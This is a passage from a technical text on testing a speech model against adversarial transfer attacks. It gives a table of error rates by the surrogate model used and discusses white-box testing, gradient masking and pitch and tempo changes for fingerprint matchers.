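|---|---|
| The public model | 25.9% |
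| The defence method and other speech | 44.6% |
| The defence method and the private training data | 49.1% |
| The private model itself | 57.8% |

An operator who used only the public model as a surrogate would have estimated an error rate less than half the white-box figure. The white-box test needs no guess about the surrogate, and it gives a reasonable estimate of how bad a transfer attack with the same budget could be. A transfer attack can still exceed that estimate if a defence hides its gradients, because this can weaken the white-box attack. If any surrogate attack does better than the white-box attack, the operator should suspect hidden gradients and repeat the white-box test with a stronger attack.

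For a fingerprint matcher, the tests should also include changes of pitch and tempo.
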